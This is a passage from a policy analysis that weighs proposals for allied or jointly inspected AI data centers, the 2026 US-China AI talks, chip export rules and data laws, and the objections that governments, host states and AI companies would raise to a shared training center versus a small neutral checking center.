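| Single project for the riskiest AI | Rivals included | Not specified | A new joint institution |

The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes the allied partnership in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He calls a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable", because advanced AI has military uses and the risk of theft would be too high. He models the partnership on the F-35 fighter program, in which the United States leads and its partners fall into three tiers by how much they contribute. American agencies would protect the chips, and private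 companies would take part and profit.

Belfield considers giving members formal votes, using unanimity, majority rule or votes weighted by funding. He expects these systems would cause deadlock or let the allies outvote the United States, so the allies could probably only object or withdraw. An ally that withdrew could leave its share of the chips behind, much as Iran was left with a stake in a French plant. But some allies could threaten to withhold future supplies, because Dutch companies make essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips.

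China could not join the project, but it might be allowed to inspect it. The project could tell China about planned training runs and share edited results of safety tests. Belfield argues that a rival would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from a joint project, because the United States could not easily persuade several allies to support such an attack in secret. This is plausible, but his plan would also keep the best chips away from China, so inspections might only confirm to Beijing that it was falling behind. Belfield ranks the allied project above a private or national one for safety and legitimacy, but below both for feasibility.

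Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strong AI research that cannot stay at the frontier alone. The partnership would bring researchers and chips together in a few core facilities, and members could receive rights to the models in proportion to their contributions. It would avoid using chips that are located in non-member countries or have foreign owners, since a foreign government could cut off access in a crisis.

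The partnership would still need American-designed chips, so the United States could block its growth without seizing anything. The partnership would also do little to verify an agreement between the two leading powers, because neither would be a member. Its members could be more useful as hosts or operators of a neutral center, because a country that had already run a large data center with several others would have the necessary engineers and legal arrangements.

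CERN and Intelsat, the international satellite organization founded in 1964, are common models for such projects, but they suggest different memberships. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results public, which made cooperation across political divides easier. A center that studied AI safety or medicine could follow CERN's example and include rivals, but one that trained frontier models could not publish everything, because the weights would be valuable to an army.

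Intelsat gave members votes in proportion to their investment, and the United States began with a majority. The Soviet Union stayed out and later founded a competing network, while China joined in 1977. An AI project with weighted votes could also begin among allies and admit others later. But the United States has five times as much computing capacity as China, so it would dominate any vote based on contributions, and China would be unlikely to entrust its models or chips to the project. Equal votes would keep China from being outvoted but would let either side block any decision.

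Harack and colleagues describe the approach that most clearly requires rivals to work together. States would allow the riskiest kinds of AI in a single joint project and ban them everywhere else. This could end the race between national projects and put the most dangerous work under common oversight. The states would still have to verify the ban in every other country with enough chips, which includes searching for hidden clusters.

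A single project would make the choice of host even more important. If A and B each moved all 100 of their units into it, a host that sided with A could leave A with 200 and B with nothing. The rivals would be unlikely to take that risk in one building, so they would probably have to divide the project among several hosts, keep substantial computing power at home for ordinary uses, or wait for chip locks that both trusted.

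## Sovereignty and competitiveness objections from states and companies

Neither the United States nor China appears to have said publicly whether it would accept a jointly inspected data center. Most of their objections must therefore be inferred from their policies on what such a center would need, including foreign chips, foreign inspectors and data that crosses borders. Some of those policies changed in the last weeks of 2026.

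### The talks of 2026

In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, and in September they set up the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to the White House fact sheet in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither arrangement includes any verification or enforcement.

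The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls on chips were not part of the AI discussions with China, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. If a shared training center used the best American chips, diplomats could not agree on it without revisiting those controls.

In September, American and Chinese security experts also proposed nuclear-style safeguards for AI, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The proposals came from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who both took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems.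 Jiang wants a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of human control and a military hotline. These rules concern how armed forces use AI, and the report mentions no inspection of data centers. Neither government has publicly endorsed them, so they are weak evidence of support for a shared facility.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. VOA (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the meeting that the two sides would discuss how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced AI. It also reported that the incident mechanism was not yet working. Shared tests would help a neutral checking center, because both states would have to accept the tests it ran. After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans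 Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports that he said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Bessent did not mention a limit on training in either statement.

Even with political support, each government would need an institution to run its side of a facility. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither the United States nor China has one with both the expertise to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for five leading developers, but the arrangements are voluntary and it cannot block a release. In China, several ministries and security agencies share responsibility, and none is clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models.

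This gap would matter most in an emergency. In The Straits Times, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says Chinese officials may wait days for the top leadership to decide on a response before they talk to the United States. At the shared center, a three-day stoppage would cost about $13 million. The states could reduce such delays by agreeing in advance which alarms stop a run automatically and who may restart it.

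### Why the leader and the follower would value a center differently

Estimates of computing power vary, but the United States is far ahead in all of them. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of AI computing capacity at 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, a fivefold difference. Epoch AI's figures imply that China has two million H100-equivalents, which would be roughly 10 percent of the 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide. Richardson and colleagues cite a lower American share, 54 percent, but that figure is for data centers in general.

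The table shows how long each state would need for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in its own hall of the shared center, depending on how the states divided the chips.

| Division of the 100,000 H100-equivalents | American hall | Chinese hall |
|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | 290 days | 290 days |
| Five to one, like present capacity | 174 days | 870 days |

An equal split of computing capacity would remove the American advantage in the only place where large runs were legal. A five-to-one split would preserve it, but China would need more than two years for a run that the United States could finish in less than six months. Each side could rightly call the other's preferred split unfair.

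An equal split would also burden China more, since 50,000 H100-equivalents would be 2.5 percent of its estimated stock and about 0.3 percent of the American stock. In return, though, China would be assured that the United States was not pulling further ahead, while the United States would get an assurance about a rival it thinks it is already beating.

Delay can also affect the two sides unequally. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China and every model above the cap has to wait three months for checks. If both countries are training such models, the lead stays at eight months. If only American models are large enough to need checking, the lead falls to five months and stays there until Chinese models reach the same size. It doesn't shrink further with each new American model because each is delayed by the same three months.

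The side that is ahead in AI could still want the center if it feared losing control of its own systems, or if it expected its rival to catch up and wanted inspection in place by then. Its willingness depends partly on how long it expects its lead to last. In September, Trump put the American lead at a year or more, while IAPS estimated seven to eight months. If IAPS is right, the United States has less to lose by accepting inspection than Trump believes.

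### The United States

After the September summit, Trump said that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes his claim that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead. His remarks are the clearest official statement of the leading country's objection to a shared data center, although he was not discussing one.

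On November 20, Trump said that his administration would not let American companies build data centers abroad, because China would take the facilities, and threatened companies that tried with "a tremendous tax". No rule yet puts this into effect. Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reports that he gave no details of enforcement and had not yet told his own officials. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) explains that Congress holds the power to tax, and that the Democrats, who won both chambers in the November elections, take control in January 2027.

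If it became policy, American companies could not build or run a shared center in a neutral country unless the government made an exception. A center in the United States would comply, but China would have to trust its rival as host. American voters might also object. In local ballots decided by November 20, they favored limits on data centers in 53 of 54 cases, and the presence of Chinese inspectors would be unlikely to make a new center more popular.

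The Commerce Department's chip rule is a more definite obstacle, because it took effect on November 19. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will give companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

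The department wants to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they cannot legally buy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

A shared training center would be very hard to fit under this rule. A Chinese hall with 50,000 H100s would be about 67 times the limit. Putting an international organization in charge would probably not help, because the rule also covers customers that train models for Chinese companies, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The limit also applies across linked sites, so the states could not avoid it by splitting one cluster into many small ones.

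The government that created these legal obstacles can remove them. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the department will review license applications case by case. The rule concerns access for companies, so it is also unclear how officials would treat a center that two governments ran jointly. An American developer would want a clear answer before taking a model there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that the November rule removed an earlier control on exports of model weights, but the government had used another export order in June to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's models.

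Analysts also raise political objections. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the US-China dialogue to remain an exchange of technical advice, with no mutual limits and no discussion of export controls. They expect trust to grow slowly and think it is too early to bargain over restrictions. They criticize the former official Chris McGuire, who wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. He too would leave export controls out of the talks.

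The best reply to the US government is that a shared center would give it more control over chips than some of the sales it already permits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption against exporting certain chips to China in January 2026 and introduced individual review of applications. It limits shipments of each product to half the amount sold for use in the United States, and it relies on the buyer to screen remote users. In a shared center, American inspectors on site could check directly who used the chips. This reply addresses diversion well but does little to answer the competitive objection, because users could still train models on well-guarded chips.

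### China

Chinese officials say they support cooperation on AI safety as long as it does not become a pretext for keeping technology from China. Before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which promises joint action to protect AI supply chains and stop the theft or smuggling of AI technology. VOA reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. China has also proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. These positions suggest that China would prefer a data center under a broad international body to one run by American allies.

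An editorial in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, went further and discussed an online joke, "US data, computing in China", about what American companies might do if voters blocked data centers at home. The editorial claims that construction costs $5.5 million to $6.5 million per megawatt in China and $8 million to $12 million in the United States. At those prices, a 200-megawatt shared center would cost $300 million to $1.3 billion less to build in China, or 4 to 16 percent of the $8 billion total. The editorial also says a Chinese site takes about 12 months to build and an American one more than three years, although Epoch AI finds that even the largest sites take less than two years.

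The editorial presents this as commercial cooperation and does not mention inspections or limits on training. It acknowledges that the idea is far from reality, which it attributes to Washington, and calls for strict safeguards for data involving national security, personal privacy or critical infrastructure. Those exceptions would cover much of what a frontier developer might want to protect, so even a friendly Chinese proposal would leave a lot of data outside any shared data center.

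Under China's Data Security Law of 2021, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval, and companies need a government security review before sending "important" data abroad. American rules have restricted transfers of large sets of Americans' sensitive personal data to China since 2025. A data center outside both countries could therefore break one country's law by receiving training data and the other's by showing that data to inspectors.

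The two governments could exempt the center by treaty, and some designs would require exempting much less data than others. In the earlier two-week example, a neutral checking center draws 300 of 300,000 segments. About 0.1 percent of the training data would therefore cross a border, along with the model's saved states, whereas a shared training center needs all of the training data.

Several further objections are inferences. China might see a fixed cap, enforced by foreign inspectors, as a way to keep it in second place. If it relied on American chips, its hall would also depend on a licensing policy that loosened in January and tightened in November, and Chinese officials would have to plan for another change during the center's lifetime. They could use Huawei chips instead. The data center at Horinger already does so on nearly the scale of the whole shared center. But the Commerce Department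 warned in 2025 that using Huawei's advanced chips could violate American export rules, so a neutral operator might want Washington's consent to use those too.

A shared center would keep model weights under two keys, which also conflicts with Chinese developers' practice of publishing the weights of most of their models. MacCarthy and Schonander expect China to see pressure on open models as a backdoor attempt to make it less competitive. A reasonable reply is to restrict only models above the cap. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 percent of the compute that a 10²⁶ FLOP cap would allow, so its developer could still have published it. But Chinese models are growing, so the conflict would return once the best of them needed the shared center.

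The best general reply to Beijing is that the country that is behind gains most from seeing what the leader does. Without an agreement, the United States can use its larger stock of chips to move further ahead in secret. An agreement would let Chinese inspectors learn the size of every large American training run and test the resulting models. China would benefit more if the cap rose on an agreed schedule, because a permanent cap would preserve whatever advantage the United States had at the start.

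### Possible host states

Countries that want to host data centers have mostly tried to reassure Washington. The November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials see a higher risk that the chips will reach China. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, answered that his government could help the United States check companies there, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. On December 1 the American official Jacob Helberg said he wanted Singapore to set the standard for trusted data centers, which includes knowing who can use a chip remotely. Malaysia has told its data centers to disclose their chip imports and power use.

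Such offers show that some governments will accept outside checks in return for chips. They are weaker evidence that those governments would accept Chinese and American inspectors on equal terms, because the checks would serve American export policy. Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates also signed the San Francisco Declaration. China might doubt that any of them would stay neutral if Washington threatened their chip supply.

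The licensing rules push hosts further toward the United States. Katten notes that companies headquartered there need no license for shipments to the five countries if they report monthly. A host can therefore get chips most easily by letting an American company run the site, but this makes the site less acceptable to China. The Vanguard USA adds that Washington could respond with import restrictions if a country tolerated evasion. A host would want a written guarantee that chips for the shared center did not count as evasion.

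Host countries also have sovereignty concerns, though these are mostly inferred from their policies on other data centers. Richardson and colleagues describe how India and the European Commission promote local data centers to keep control over national data and infrastructure. A shared center would reduce that control, since the host would supply land and 100 to 300 megawatts of power to a building that its police could not enter and its companies might not be allowed to use. The center could also become a target in other countries' wars.

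The members could compensate hosts for these burdens with new power plants or a reserved share of the computing. Many hosts have already accepted foreign control of data centers. Among the AI projects in Richardson and colleagues' dataset of data centers outside the United States, American companies operate 56 percent by investment value. A small checking center would burden its host much less. One hundred chips would need only 100 to 300 kilowatts, so the host would not have to give up a large share of its grid for foreign use.

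In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, head of the Russian Direct Investment Fund, said he could imagine Russia, China and the United States having a joint data center within two to three years, powered partly by cheap Russian energy. He conceded that the idea might seem premature. Fakti (2026) reports that he named no site, capacity, budget or companies, and that nobody announced an agreement. Dmitriev presented the idea as economic cooperation, not as a means of verification. The American chip rule restricts Russia as well as China, so such a center would face the same licensing problem with both countries.

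### AI companies

No leading AI company appears to have taken a public position on shared data centers. According to the Institute for Progress, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said they would support managing the pace of AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support the technical and governance tools for managing that pace internationally. These leaders and employees could still oppose training models in a building that a rival government helps to guard.

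However, some evidence suggests that American developers would object to giving China access to their models. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the Mythos model. A June 2026 executive order encourages American developers to give US officials up to 30 days of access to certain new models before release, so that security agencies can run classified tests. Asia Society reports that many in the industry are uncomfortable with this and will probably resist it. They would presumably be more uncomfortable if Chinese officials took part.

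Companies would also fear leaks of their unpublished training methods. However, since April 2024 the US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. This shows that a developer will give specialists it trusts access to a model, though these specialists worked for the developer's own government.

Delay is easier to estimate. One hundred chips would take about two weeks to re-run the 300 segments in the earlier example, less than half the 30 days in the executive order. Seven hundred chips, still fewer than the 750 that trigger the American rule, would take about two days. Deliveries, false alarms and disputes would add time, so companies would want a deadline after which they could release the model unless the Verifier had found a specific fault. In a shared training center, delay would come from construction,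 repairs and the approval of each training plan, and no single deadline could cover all of them.

Companies would also worry about customers abroad. They build foreign data centers partly because some governments require data to stay in the country and partly because distant servers respond more slowly, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* explains. Trump's threatened ban puts several projects in doubt, including Google's planned $15 billion investment in Finland, according to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, which also mentions plans by Meta and Anthropic in Canada. A shared center used only for training would not affect this business, because training does not have to take place near users. If the center also had to answer users' prompts, the companies could lose customers whose laws forbid sending data abroad.

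Chinese companies might see more benefit. They already rent American chips abroad, and the November rule threatens that supply. A shared center could give them legal access to better chips if they accepted inspection. American companies could oppose the arrangement because it helped their competitors, even if it did them no direct harm.

Both groups would ask what stops a company in a third country from overtaking them. About 10 percent of AI computing capacity is outside American and Chinese control, on Abecassis and colleagues' figures. Ten percent of 20.2 million chips is about two million H100-equivalents, enough in principle to complete a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about a week. These chips belong to many owners, so no single outsider could do this soon. Most frontier chips also depend on American technology, and the November rule shows that the United States can attach conditions to them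 almost anywhere. If China supported the agreement, the two powers could probably make compliance a condition of supply. Outsiders could then fairly complain that they had no part in setting the limits they were following.

### Which objections a small checking center avoids

Many of these objections are about where frontier models are trained, and they become much weaker if training stays in the home country. The ratings below are judgments based on the designs in the earlier examples.

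| Objection | Neutral checking center | Shared training center |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign inspectors | Applies at national sites, where recorders need checking | Applies at the center and at national sites |
| Loss of control over strategic computing | Slight | Serious |
| American chip rules | Possibly avoidable with fewer than about 750 H100s | License or exemption needed |
| Data laws | Apply to sampled records | Apply to all training data |
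| Dependence on a host | Slight, because the check can move elsewhere | Serious |
| Delay | Days or weeks for each model | Continues through construction, training and repairs |
| Exposure of methods | Limited to sampled records if the machines are secure | Much greater |
| Loss of a lead | Comes from the cap and from delay | Comes also from how states divide the chips |
| Gains by outsiders | Applies | Applies |

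The chip rule is the clearest difference. With about 100 H100s, the checking center in the example would have 13 percent of the computing power that triggers the new restriction. It could still need a license, because shipments of any size to countries such as Singapore require one. A larger workload could also push the center over the limit. Re-running 0.1 percent of the computation done on China's estimated two million H100-equivalents would take about 2,000 chips.

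The states also could not simply start with a checking center and let it grow into a training center. According to National Law Review, chips already in a foreign data center can need new authorization if their use changes. A small center might therefore begin under existing rules, but moving to training would require a separate political decision in Washington.

A checking center does not avoid the objection to foreign inspectors, because both states still have to trust the recorders at national sites. The United States would have to allow American companies' cables to be fitted with recorders that Chinese engineers had examined, and China would have to accept recorders examined by American engineers on its own companies' cables. A shared training center would move the most sensitive inspections to neutral ground, but national sites would still be inspected. Neither design is much of an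 improvement for a government that objects mainly to foreigners in its own data centers.

A smaller building also doesn't answer the leader's objection to being limited at all. A state that expects to win a race has little reason to accept a cap, however discreet the checks are. The Institute for Progress tries to work around this by recommending that the United States extend its lead and develop verification at the same time. It wants a consortium of government and industry to build a "fully verifiable data center", and the dialogue with China to help prepare verification measures. The United States could build such a center at home, without Chinese staff or an export license, and learn how much the checks slow down ordinary work. China could do the same. But neither would have much reason to believe results from equipment that only its rival had examined, so each would eventually have to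 let the other's engineers in.
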